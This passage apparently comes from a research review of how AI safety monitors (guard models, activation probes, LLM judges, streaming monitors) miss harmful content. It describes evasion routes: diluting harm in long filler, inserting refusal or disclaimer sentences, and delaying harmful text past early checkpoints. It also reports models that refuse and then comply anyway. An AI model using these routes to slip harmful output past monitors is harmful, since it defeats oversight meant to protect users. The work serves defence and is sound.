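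The best segment size or value of τ varies with the length of the text. Chen and colleagues therefore used one part of the benchmark to choose settings for each length, separately for prompts and responses, and tested them on the rest. The system first runs the unmodified guard and keeps any "unsafe" verdict. Otherwise it looks up the setting for that length and runs the guard again, unless the setting is to do nothing.

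The table below gives means for six guards. F1 combines recall and precision into one number that is high only when both are high. For the last two test sets, Chen and colleagues took model responses from other benchmarks and lengthened them with Wikipedia text.

| Measure | No repair | Splitting | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, LongGuard texts | 64.9% | 82.0% | 76.4% |
| False-positive rate, LongGuard texts | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
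| F1, lengthened Qwen3Guard test responses | 51.8% | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| False-positive rate, same responses | 26.3% | 31.5% | 20.4% |
| F1, lengthened ReasoningShield test responses | 53.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| False-positive rate, same responses | 24.9% | 23.7% | 15.8% |
| Tokens processed at 256 words | 1.00× | 1.44× | 1.48× |
| Tokens processed at 32,768 words | 1.00× | 2.94× | 1.76× |

Splitting improved the main score by an average of 21.8 points, and sharpening by 12.6, across five test sets, two of which consist of attacks in long prompts. The weakest guards gained the most. Splitting added 40 points for each of the two NemotronGuard models, but 1.8 for Qwen3Guard and nothing for PolyGuard.

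On the LongGuard texts, splitting also raised the false-positive rate by 12.5 points. Lowering the guard's threshold can also raise both recall and false positives, so part of the recall gain may not reflect better detection. The ReasoningShield responses are stronger evidence, since F1 rose by 22 points while the false-positive rate fell slightly.

Smaller segments cause more false alarms because each segment is another chance to trigger one. When Chen and colleagues split every text into 512-word segments, the false-positive rate rose from 14.2% for a 256-word text, which fits in one segment, to 34.9% for a 32,768-word text, which has 64. With 64-word segments, the longest texts had 512 segments and the rate reached 75.5%.

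Nearly all of the 64 segments contain only filler, and even a very low false-alarm rate on them can explain the rise to 34.9%. If the harmless test sample still causes a false alarm 14.2% of the time and false alarms on the other 63 segments are independent, a rate of about 0.4% per segment is enough. This filler had already passed a panel of guards, so ordinary, unfiltered text could cause false alarms more often.

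Splitting the text accounts for most of the improvement, and choosing settings by length adds little. The unmodified guards had a mean score of 61.8% over the five test sets. Using one fixed segment size for all texts raised the mean to 82.2%, and the full scheme, which chooses settings by length, raised it to 83.6%. Choosing by length may help mainly with short texts, because splitting them lowers scores. At 256 words, the unmodified guards did better than any version that split the text. An operator who wants a simple system could leave short texts whole and use one segment size for the rest.

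At the longest length, splitting makes the guard process almost three times as many tokens as a single pass, compared with 1.8 times for sharpening. But splitting works with any guard, including one that the operator can reach only as an online service, whereas sharpening requires access to the guard's attention heads, so in practice the guard must be an open-weight model.

A fixed τ also can't fully offset dilution, because the score gap needed to hold attention keeps growing with length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tests an adjustment that grows with length too. In models that have to find a relevant document among many, it multiplies attention scores by a factor that increases with the logarithm of the collection's size. The same adjustment might suit guard models, but the experiments measure retrieval, not harm detection.

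### Averages and maxima in activation probes

An activation probe can run into dilution without using attention at all. It gives each token a score and must then combine thousands of scores into one verdict. If sⱼ is the score of token j in a text of n tokens, a mean probe computes

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

and a probe that takes the maximum computes

S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

Suppose harmful tokens score +2, harmless tokens score −1, and a probe flags any text whose overall score is above 0. A text of 100 harmful and 150 harmless tokens has a mean of (200 − 150)/250 = +0.2, so a probe that uses the mean flags it. If the same 100 harmful tokens are surrounded by 31,900 harmless ones, the mean is (200 − 31,900)/32,000 = −0.99, almost the same as for an entirely harmless text, and the probe misses it. The maximum is +2 in both cases, so a probe that uses the maximum flags both texts.

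Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because a single high score is enough to flag the whole text. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores +2, a 250-token text will rarely contain such a token, but a harmless text of 900,000 tokens will contain nine on average, and the probe will almost certainly flag it.

A compromise is to average over a short window and take the highest of these averages. In a ten-token window, one stray token at +2 among nine at −1 gives an average of −0.7, which is below the threshold, while ten harmful tokens in a row still give +2. Kramár and colleagues built such a probe for Google's Gemini models. Within each window it uses a weighted average,

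S = maxₜ ( Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ ),

where both sums run over the ten tokens ending at position t, vⱼ is the token's score and αⱼ is a weight that the probe learns to give it. The full probe combines ten such units, each with its own scores and weights.

The probes had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Nearly all of them were trained on short texts and then tested on very long ones. The harmless long texts combined ordinary coding requests with whole software repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The attack texts were built in a similar way, with a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

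| Monitor | How it combines the text | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | Learned weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving-average probe | Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe switched to maxima after training | Highest token score in each unit | 0.0% | 44.0% |
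| Probe selected by Kramár and colleagues | Highest ten-token weighted average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long texts too | Learned weighted average over all tokens | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge | Reads the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted as a judge | Reads the text | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The mean probe missed only 13.7% of short attacks, so length explains almost all of its failure on long ones. The attention probe can learn to give harmful tokens more weight, but it uses a softmax over the whole text and so is subject to the dilution described above. In Kramár and colleagues' results, it raised no false alarms and missed most attacks, which contradicts their statement that attention probes flag too many long texts.

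Training on long texts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short texts because the internal states of a million-token text take up so much memory. The selected probe nearly matched its error rates on long texts without the extra resources.

Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on short texts, so some of the false-alarm rates in the table might fall if an operator set it on long texts instead. The improvement is also specific to length. The same selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

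A maximum suits harm that a short passage reveals by itself much better than harm that builds up gradually. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations where a lot is at stake for the user. Probes that averaged over the whole conversation, with equal or learned weights, did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole exchange.

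Kramár and colleagues monitored only the inputs to Gemini and left outputs to future work. Averages and maxima are calculated the same way for outputs, but the error rates may differ, because a model's internal states while it writes a harmful answer could be easier or harder to recognise than its states while it reads a harmful request inside a large code collection.

### A probe backed by a larger model

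Kramár and colleagues also combined their selected probe with a prompted language model in a cascade, so that the language model reads only the doubtful cases. Two thresholds divide the probe's scores:

- at or below τ₁, the system treats the text as harmless;
- between τ₁ and τ₂, the language model decides;
- at or above τ₂, the system treats the text as harmful.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower overall error. Kramár and colleagues report in one place that 8% of texts went to Flash and in another that about 3% did. The confidence intervals for the error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The error figure also does not show how well the cascade does on long attacks, because it is a weighted average over nine test sets, most of which contain short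 texts, and it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

The second stage can only correct errors on texts that the first stage passes to it. In the example above, the mean probe gave the long harmful text a score of −0.99, barely different from the −1 of a harmless text. If τ₁ is high enough to clear harmless texts, it will clear this one too, and the larger model will never read it. A cascade therefore needs a first stage that either detects a short harmful passage in a long text or at least gives the text an uncertain score.

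## Refusals and disclaimers that accompany harmful content

Some monitors pass answers that open with a refusal but then give harmful help, because they have learned to treat signs of refusal as evidence of safety. Feng, Zang and colleagues call this the refusal-cue shortcut in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026).

Models also give such mixed answers when no one has planted the refusal. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave 110 harmful requests to a code-writing model fine-tuned on harmful material. On 83 of them, the model began with a refusal and then produced harmful content.

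### How training data teaches the shortcut

To train a guard model, developers need safe and unsafe responses to harmful prompts. They often get the safe ones from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and the unsafe ones from models without it. Refusals and the label "harmless" therefore nearly always occur together.

Feng and colleagues counted how often refusals are labeled "harmless" in two widely used training sets. WildGuardMix, the training set for WildGuard, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, and all 10,651 refusals among them are labeled "harmless". In GR-Train, the training set for GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

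A classifier could do well on this data without learning much about harm. If it labelled every refusal harmless and everything else harmful, it would be right on

(10,651 + 8,341) / 21,286 = 0.89,

or 89% of these WildGuardMix responses, where 8,341 is the number of harmful responses without a refusal. On GR-Train it would be right 93% of the time.

Judges may learn the same association from preference data, which labels the better of two answers. In the safety data that *UNMASK* (2026) analyses, a response that opens with an apology or refusal is preferred in 78% of cases.

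Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal whether a judge is relying on apologies to identify safe answers. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gives the example of a test set in which 80% of the safe answers contain an apology. A judge could agree with the human labels on such a set just by recognising apologies.

### Judges that compare two answers

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges from five model families, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. They showed the judges 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation, and asked which answer in each pair was safer. They then made five superficial changes: an apology at the start, a made-up authority, a friendly closing offer of help, a longer wording with the same meaning, and a swap in the order of the two answers.

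One test asked judges to compare the safety of each answer with that of an altered copy. The correct verdict is a tie, since the change does not affect safety. The score is the altered copy's percentage of wins minus the original's, so an unbiased judge scores 0 and one that always prefers the altered copy scores 100. When the change was an added apology, GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, GPT-4o 83 and Claude 3 Haiku 67.

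The other test was closer to real use. It compared answers from two different models, altered all the answers from one of them, and measured how far that model's win rate moved. An apology moved the win rate by at most 15 points, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Swapping the order of the answers moved it by up to 29 points. The closing offer and the longer wording had almost no effect.

The two results for apologies are compatible because even a slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison when two answers differ only in an apology. In real pairs, other differences usually outweigh that preference. A score of 97 therefore doesn't mean that an apology hides 97% of harmful answers. Neither test measures a false-negative rate, because the judges chose the safer of two answers and did not label single answers as harmful.

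A 15-point shift is still large enough to change which model looks safer. Repeating the comparisons unchanged moved win rates by less than one point.

Two Cohere judges behaved differently from the rest. Command R Plus was almost unaffected by apologies in both tests, while Command R was biased against them, with scores of −49 on near-identical pairs and −8 points in the realistic test. Mistral Large favoured apologies in near-identical pairs but moved by only one point in the realistic test. In most families, larger models agreed with human raters more often, but this agreement did not predict resistance to superficial changes.

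Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried panels, in which several judges vote and the majority decides. The best panel combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. It was much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected its verdicts. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B have opposite biases on order, so their errors can cancel out. But both favour apologies, and together they can outvote Command R Plus.

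### Harmless text around unchanged answers

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, directly measured how often judges miss harmful answers. They tested four open-weight safety judges and Selene Mini, a general-purpose judge, on 100 answers, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human annotators. They added harmless text after each answer, or both before and after it, and left the answer itself unchanged.

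| Judge | False-negative rate, original answers | Text added after | Text added before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Selene Mini | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

WildGuard was the most accurate of the four safety judges on the original answers and the least accurate on the altered ones. It labelled all 100 altered answers safe, including the harmless ones it had wrongly flagged before they were altered.

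The HarmBench classifier's false-negative rate rose to 0.94 when Eiras and colleagues extended the text after the answer to a few pages, although the classifier looks steady with the shorter additions in the last column. Rewriting the answers as stories, with no added text, also raised the rate, from 0.12 to 0.36.

With only 50 harmful answers, each miss changes the miss rate by two percentage points. Llama Guard 3 went from 2 misses to 14, a miss rate of 28% with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 42%. WildGuard's drop in performance is far too large to be chance. ShieldGemma improved with text after the answer, which is harder to explain and shows that added text does not always push a judge towards "safe".

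### Wording, position and length

Eiras and colleagues describe the added text as benign, but it is worded as a refusal. The monitors could therefore have reacted to the text's refusal wording, its position, or its length.

Their results only partly separate these causes. WildGuard failed completely when the added text came only after the answer, so an opening refusal was not necessary for it to fail. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed far more harmful answers when text also came before the answer, but that version was also longer. The long additions that defeated the HarmBench classifier also contained more refusal language. A clean test would need neutral text of the same length in the same places.

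LongGuard used neutral filler, so it offers a rough comparison. WildGuard did well in that test on texts of 256 words, so a few paragraphs of extra text are unlikely to explain a complete failure by themselves. But WildGuard's recall was 14% at 4,096 words, so dilution alone can cause losses as large as the HarmBench classifier's on long additions.

Feng and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They inserted a single refusal sentence at the start, middle or end of harmful responses and compared its effect with that of a sentence that expressed no refusal, using three sentences of each kind. The table shows the share of all harmful responses that a guard flagged at first but passed after at least one of the three insertions.

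| Guard | Control at start | Refusal at start | Refusal in middle | Refusal at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 0.7% | 37.7% | 18.9% | 19.6% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 5.0% | 21.7% | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 5.7% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 4.6% | 18.1% | 8.5% | 23.8% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 4.3% | 6.4% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 5.0% | 8.9% | 4.3% | 16.7% |
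| Qwen3Guard-8B | 3.9% | 6.0% | 2.1% | 3.6% |

Refusal wording affects verdicts by itself, because one sentence is too short to dilute the harmful content much. WildGuard flagged 67.4% of the original harmful responses, but it flagged only 29.7% both in their original form and with each of the three opening refusals. The effect grew as the inserted text expressed a more complete refusal, and a fragment that expressed no refusal changed no verdicts.

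A refusal can mislead a monitor even when it doesn't come first. Both sizes of Llama Guard 3 and the smaller Qwen3Guard did worst when the refusal came at the end. On a second test set, WildGuard failed on 55% to 59% of harmful responses, wherever the refusal was placed. A monitor that discounted only the opening lines of an answer would therefore still be vulnerable. Eiras and colleagues likewise found that text after the answer was enough to defeat WildGuard.

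Mistaking these responses for refusals only partly explains why guards pass them. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard give a separate verdict on whether a response is a refusal. When an inserted sentence changed the harm verdict, it also changed the refusal verdict in 62% of cases for WildGuard and 19% for Qwen3Guard-8B. In the remaining cases, the refusal wording lowered the harm score without making the guard classify the whole response as a refusal.

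### What later tests add about monitors in 2026

The two studies from March 2025 show that refusals can change safety verdicts and that judges differ greatly, but they used models that are now old, so they can't provide an error rate for a monitor that a company runs today. Some of the tested models are still in use. For example, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses WildGuard to label refusals and harmful responses.

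Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested newer judges on 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals. They added short texts to the answers and counted how many correct verdicts changed. To measure how often verdicts change without a new edit, they gave most of the judges the original answers again and gave Llama Guard 4 the altered answers again. A change smaller than this background rate can't be distinguished from noise.

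| Judge | Correct "unsafe" verdicts lost after a refusal | Lost after a disclaimer | Verdicts that vary on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
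| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Most of these judges were barely affected, so language models that judge safety can avoid the shortcut. Of the two guard models, Llama Guard 4 missed some harmful answers because of the added text, while the changes in gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts stayed below its background rate.

Disclaimers had much less effect than refusals, and sometimes they improved detection. Adding a moralising remark to the end of answers led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful answers it had previously missed, and it still flagged every harmful answer it had caught before.

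Asking the same judge again does not remove the error. When Zhou, Ye and colleagues took the majority of three GPT-4o-mini verdicts, the loss after a refusal only fell from 19.9% to 18.2%. The errors also varied by subject, with GPT-4o-mini making them on 46% of the disinformation answers it had first judged correctly but on none of the 17 malware answers. An added sentence may blend in better with prose than with code.

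This test combined the refusal with another framing device, so the refusal may not account for the whole effect. The general-purpose judges were small or mid-sized models, and the harmful answers came from four older models. None of these studies tested the exchange classifiers or activation probes described earlier, or the large cloud providers' output filters.

### Judging whether usable harmful content is present

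One fix is to tell the judge to disregard refusals and disclaimers. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test of how reliably models refuse, gave its prompted judges this instruction and asked them to decide only whether an answer contained content that directly helps with the unsafe request. An answer with such content counted as fulfilling the request even if it opened with a refusal, while an answer that opened by agreeing but gave no real help counted as a refusal.

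With this instruction, GPT-4o correctly classified 79.6% of the answers that human annotators had marked as fulfilling the request and 96.5% of the rest. It missed more of the fulfilling answers when asked to reason step by step first. Xie and colleagues included the instruction in every version of their prompt, so their results do not show how much it helped.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues come closer to isolating that effect, because both GPT-4o-mini rows in the table come from the same model. The general instructions already included a warning that an answer can begin with a refusal and still be unsafe, yet the judge lost 19.9% of its correct verdicts. Shorter instructions to ignore tone and look only for usable harmful content reduced the loss to 1.7%. The wording evidently matters, so an operator has to test it rather than assume that a warning is enough.

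Instructions do not always change a judge's behaviour. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges safety policies that differed from the ones the judges had presumably learned in training. The judges mostly kept to their own boundary between safe and unsafe. This is less of a problem for an instruction to ignore disclaimers, which does not ask a judge to redefine harm. But the result does suggest that a judge trained to link refusal strongly with safety may keep doing so even when instructed otherwise. Zhou, Ye and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 in its standard format, which contained no instruction to ignore disclaimers, so an operator who uses it that way needs a different fix.

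A rule about usable content also has to cover borderline cases. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) gives harmful help priority over every other feature of an answer, even when the answer is cut off. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) treats a refusal followed by general principles as compliance only if the principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request. Otherwise, the answer counts as a refusal or as unclear. In that study, the judge declined to assess 34 of 800 answers, and people had to label them by hand. A live monitor that did the same would give no usable verdict on some of the most sensitive text.

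Checking whether a model refused is a poor substitute for this kind of judgement. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, when the models received no special opening, WildGuard labelled only 62% of their non-refusing answers to unsafe prompts as harmful.

### Training on mixed answers

Developers can also break the link between refusal and safety in the training data by adding harmful answers that contain refusals, or safe answers that do not look like refusals.

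*HarmBench* (2024), a test set with its own classifier, took the first route by including plain refusals, answers with warnings, and answers that decline at first and then comply in the classifier's training examples. This may explain why the classifier's false-negative rate stayed at 0.12 when Eiras and colleagues added text on both sides. But training on mixed answers did not protect it against long additions. A few such examples may also not be enough, since GR-Train contains 114 harmful refusals and both GuardReasoner models still showed the shortcut.

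The Aegis2 training set follows the second approach, with 5,200 added safe responses written by a language model. Some explain the danger, offer other help or steer the conversation elsewhere, so safe answers no longer all sound alike. Feng and colleagues tested two guards trained on Aegis2 or on data derived from it. With an opening refusal, the guards missed 5.6% and 4.9% of harmful responses, close to the 5.3% and 3.6% they missed with control sentences. The comparison is encouraging but not conclusive, because these guards differ from the others in more than their training data.

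Feng and colleagues tried to repair seven trained guards without retraining them. They identified the attention heads and neurons most involved in the shortcut and switched them off permanently. The average loss after an opening refusal fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The repair also reduced errors from refusals in the middle and at the end, although they had used only opening refusals to find the components. Like sharpening, this repair requires access to the guard's internals.

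The repair can reduce precision, the share of flags that are correct. Across the seven guards, the average F1 score on unaltered responses hardly changed, but Llama Guard 3-1B flagged more harmless responses after the repair. Its precision, calculated from its published recall and F1, fell from about 70% to 56%.

### True refusals that monitors flag

A monitor that ignores refusal wording might flag real refusals, which often mention the harmful subject. Blocking a real refusal does the user little harm, because the user gets no help either way. But flagging them inflates a company's count of harmful answers and, in an evaluation, makes a model look less safe than it is.

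Published error rates depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. Xie and colleagues counted every unhelpful answer as a refusal, including nonsense and repetition of the request. In their test, WildGuard recognised 97.7% of the answers that fulfilled the request but only 73.8% of refusals, while the HarmBench classifier recognised 48.5% and 97.2% respectively. Feng and colleagues found that WildGuard recognised 98% of refusals on a test set similar to its training data. The 73.8% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well WildGuard recognises plain, well-formed refusals.

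Removing the shortcut does not necessarily make this error much worse. After Feng and colleagues switched off the components responsible for the shortcut, the five guards that give a separate refusal verdict recognised 96.9% of true refusals on average, down from 98.9%.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues tested the error directly by adding text that made true refusals sound dangerous. A simple program that looked for refusal phrases failed on every refusal with one of these additions, but no language-model judge lost more than 2.3% of its correct verdicts with any of them. When the refusals ended with a lecturing remark, the content-only instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's error rate from 0.4% to 2.3%, a small increase given the harmful answers they recovered.

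Human annotators then checked 100 cases in which an addition had changed the judge's verdict, and confirmed that the judge was wrong in 90. In the other 10, the benchmark's classifier had mislabelled a response containing usable harmful content as a refusal.

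## Verdicts reached before a response is finished

When a response turns harmful only after a harmless opening, a monitor that gives its verdict early can miss the harm.

### Holding text back or showing it unchecked

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second. A 2,000-token answer then takes 40 seconds, and a provider that checks only complete answers keeps the user waiting the whole time. If the provider checks and releases the answer in pieces of 100 tokens, the first text appears after about two seconds. If it holds nothing back, the text appears immediately, but the user can read harmful text until the monitor reacts. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) calls this period an exposure window. Microsoft's faster streaming mode may let through 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words, which is enough for several steps of instructions.

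Showing text first also limits what a filter can do about it. AWS does not offer masking of sensitive information in its faster mode.

A provider can handle the most severe risks more strictly than others. Mishra and colleagues suggest holding back the first tokens until the first check, and still rejecting prompts outright in the most severe categories. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open-weight streaming guard and recommends a short buffer for the most severe harms. Without this buffer, the user may already have seen everything from the start of the harmful text to the guard's alarm.

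A streaming monitor adds its own delay if it is slower than the model. On one H100, a data-centre chip, Lenin and colleagues' guard takes 23.7 milliseconds to process one token from each of 64 simultaneous responses, so it can follow each response at about 42 tokens per second. If the model generates text faster than that, the provider must slow it down or let unchecked text through.

Unfinished text is also harder to judge. The first words of an answer about making a chemical may lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure. A streaming monitor can therefore stop a response that would have been harmless, or wait for more evidence while the user reads harmful text. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two common weaknesses of streaming guards to this missing context: they block too many harmless answers on sensitive subjects, and they do worse against jailbreaks, which are attempts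 to get around a model's safeguards. *SentGuard* (2026) waits for complete sentences because verdicts on single tokens are based on fragments and tend to be unstable.

### Judging early and reading on

An early "unsafe" verdict can be final, because the system stops the response and no further text reaches the user. An early "safe" verdict covers only the text so far. A monitor that keeps reading can still change that verdict, but one that stops there leaves the rest of the response unchecked.

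*PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that can report scores at intervals rather than after every token. Some versions still update their internal state at every token, so each score is based on the whole response up to that point. An operator who uses intervals needs a final check at the end of the response, or the last few tokens may go unscored. The streaming guard in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) instead labels every token as the model produces it.

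The partial-response monitor that Mishra and colleagues propose releases the full answer if no checkpoint raises an alarm. If the last checkpoint is at 30% of the response, the monitor never reads the other 70%.

### What the first third of a response reveals

Mishra and colleagues tested how early a monitor can judge a response. They fine-tuned five classifiers on complete responses, then tested them on the first 10%, 20% and so on of each response. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.036, the share of harmful items in the test set. With the first 30% of each response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response scores.

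Much of that early performance came from the prompt. Four of the five classifiers reached between 55% and 72% of their full-response score before reading any of the response. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, scored 0.05 on the prompt alone, about 0.78 with 30% of the response and 0.885 with all of it.

These averages say little about harm that begins late. Suppose that 5% of harmful answers turn harmful only after the 30% mark, and that a monitor which stops there misses all of them. If it catches 88% of the other harmful answers, its total recall is

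0.95 × 0.88 = 0.836,

or about 84%. A monitor that read on and caught late harm equally well would have a recall of 88%. Stopping early therefore costs 4.4 points of total recall, and it could never cost more than five, even though recall on late harm has fallen to zero.

A loss of that size is easy to overlook. The test set contains about 249 harmful responses, so 5% is about 12. The 95% confidence interval for Llama Guard's full-response score runs from 0.84 to 0.93, which is wide enough to hide the effect of missing 12 responses.

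The share of harmful answers in a test set that turn harmful late is also weak evidence of what that share would be in an attack. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows how the monitor works could delay the harmful part until after a checkpoint. Most harmful answers might then begin harmlessly, and the loss from stopping early would no longer be small.

Mishra and colleagues do not break down their results by where the harm begins. They also did not run the monitor from start to finish, so they cannot say how many harmful responses it would release or how much harmful text it would let through before stopping. However, they trained the classifiers only on complete responses, and a classifier trained for early verdicts might do better.

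### Training a monitor on unfinished text

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li and colleagues measured how much worse monitors trained on whole answers perform on partial ones. They trained ordinary classifiers on complete responses and tested them both on the complete response and on the growing response after each new token. They compared the results with those of their Streaming Content Monitor, which they trained to score individual tokens. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses.

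| Underlying model | Ordinary classifier, complete response | Ordinary classifier, growing response | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4 billion parameters | 96.4% | 93.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 95.7% | 88.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 98.2% | 87.8% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 92.8% | 78.6% | 97.5% |

The mismatch mainly caused false alarms. When the largest ordinary classifier judged responses as they were being written, it caught 98% of the harmful ones but also flagged 37% of the harmless ones, compared with 7% when it read complete responses. Judging each response repeatedly probably added to the false alarms, as it does when a monitor checks a long text in many windows.

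The comparison may exaggerate the problem. Li and colleagues set each system to stop a response after a certain number of suspicious tokens, up to ten, and chose the number that worked best. Three of the four ordinary classifiers did best at ten, the highest number allowed, so a higher limit might have reduced their false alarms.

To train the new monitor, Li and colleagues needed labels for individual words. A language model first labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. In harmful sentences, they marked content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and left out function words such as prepositions. This rule is crude because a harmful sentence contains many harmless nouns. They had also tried asking a language model to delete the harmful words, and comparing the word probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of an uncensored one, but neither method produced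 labels they found acceptable.

The monitor learns from these word labels and from the label of the whole response. A third part of the training loss keeps the two consistent. If h is the monitor's score for the whole response and m is the highest score of any token, this part is

L = −ln(1 − h + h × m).

If the monitor scores the whole response as harmful (h = 0.9) but scores no token above 0.1, the loss is 1.66. If one token reaches 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. The monitor therefore learns to give at least one token a high score whenever it scores the whole response as harmful. Without this loss term, the largest version's recall on harmful responses fell from 97% to 92%.

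In use, the monitor stops a response after a set number of harmful tokens. Raising that number from one to ten increased precision from about 84% to 98% and lowered recall from about 99% to 91%.

The monitor caught harmful responses after reading 18% of their tokens on average. It caught about half of them within the first 10% of the text and more than 80% within the first 30%. These figures cover only harmful responses, because the monitor must read a harmless response to the end before clearing it. It keeps reading when it finds nothing, so it can still catch harmful responses that it had not flagged by the 30% mark.

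The scores come from relatively clear cases. Li and colleagues collected about 43,600 responses but kept only the roughly 29,000 whose sentence labels agreed with the label of the whole response. Disputed or borderline answers, which a live monitor must also classify, are probably underrepresented.

Other developers have trained monitors to judge unfinished text in different ways. According to Lenin and colleagues, Qwen3Guard's developers had a model continue each response from every possible stopping point. They looked for the earliest point from which most continuations were unsafe, and a judge then confirmed it. *Predict, Don't React* trains its guard, StreamGuard, to forecast whether a response will become harmful, which doesn't require marking the exact point where it becomes unsafe. On a Qwen3Guard test set, the 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard intervened on time in 92.6%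 of cases, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard's streaming model of the same size. A forecast can come before any harmful text appears, but it may be based on the prompt rather than the response.

### Guards that judge the prompt instead of the answer

Lenin and colleagues found that problem in the first version of their own guard. They write that nearly every harmful response in typical collections is harmful from its first token. In their first training set, only 3,122 of 144,721 harmful responses, or 2.2%, had any safe text before the harm. A guard trained on such data can score well by recognising dangerous prompts, without learning to read the answers.

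One test used 332 matched pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. A guard that judges only the prompt cannot tell them apart.

| Guard's verdicts on a pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Flagged only the harmful response | 13.9% |
| Flagged both | 45.8% |
| Flagged neither | 40.4% |
| Flagged only the safe response | 0.0% |

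On the harmful responses, the guard's first alarm came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began. This suggests that the guard was reacting to the prompt, especially since it also flagged the safe response in nearly half of the pairs. On an ordinary test, these early alarms would look like excellent early detection.

Lenin and colleagues first tried to correct this by training the guard on 19,033 borderline responses labelled safe. The false-positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard had begun to classify whole subjects as safe. They then paired safe and harmful responses written by different models. The guard's accuracy on matched pairs rose to 88%, but its score on ordinary benchmarks barely improved. They suspect it had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style.

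The final correction by Lenin and colleagues uses 106,043 new responses. Each safe response is paired with a harmful one that answers the same prompt in similar words, and the same model wrote both. About half of the harmful responses begin with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. The researchers generated the safe and harmful parts of these responses separately, so they know exactly where the harm begins. In training, the tokens around that point count three times as much as the others.

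After training a copy of the guard on these responses, the researchers averaged its parameters with those of the original. The new guard has a mean F1 score of 83.6% on six English benchmarks, up from 72.8%. Qwen3Guard's best streaming model scores 81.0%, and its best models that wait for the full response score 83.6%, although they have at least five times as many parameters as the new guard. False positives fell from 1,465 to 912. Over all six benchmarks, the new guard still misses 19.5% of harmful responses and flags 14.3% of harmless ones. On WildGuardTest, which includes many adversarial prompts, it misses 30.1% of harmful responses, slightly more than the original guard did.

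The improvement may be smaller on new data. Lenin and colleagues based the corrective responses partly on the guard's errors on these benchmarks, although they kept the benchmark items out of training. They also chose the guard's thresholds on the benchmarks, but this had little effect. When they chose thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other, the score was 83.3%.

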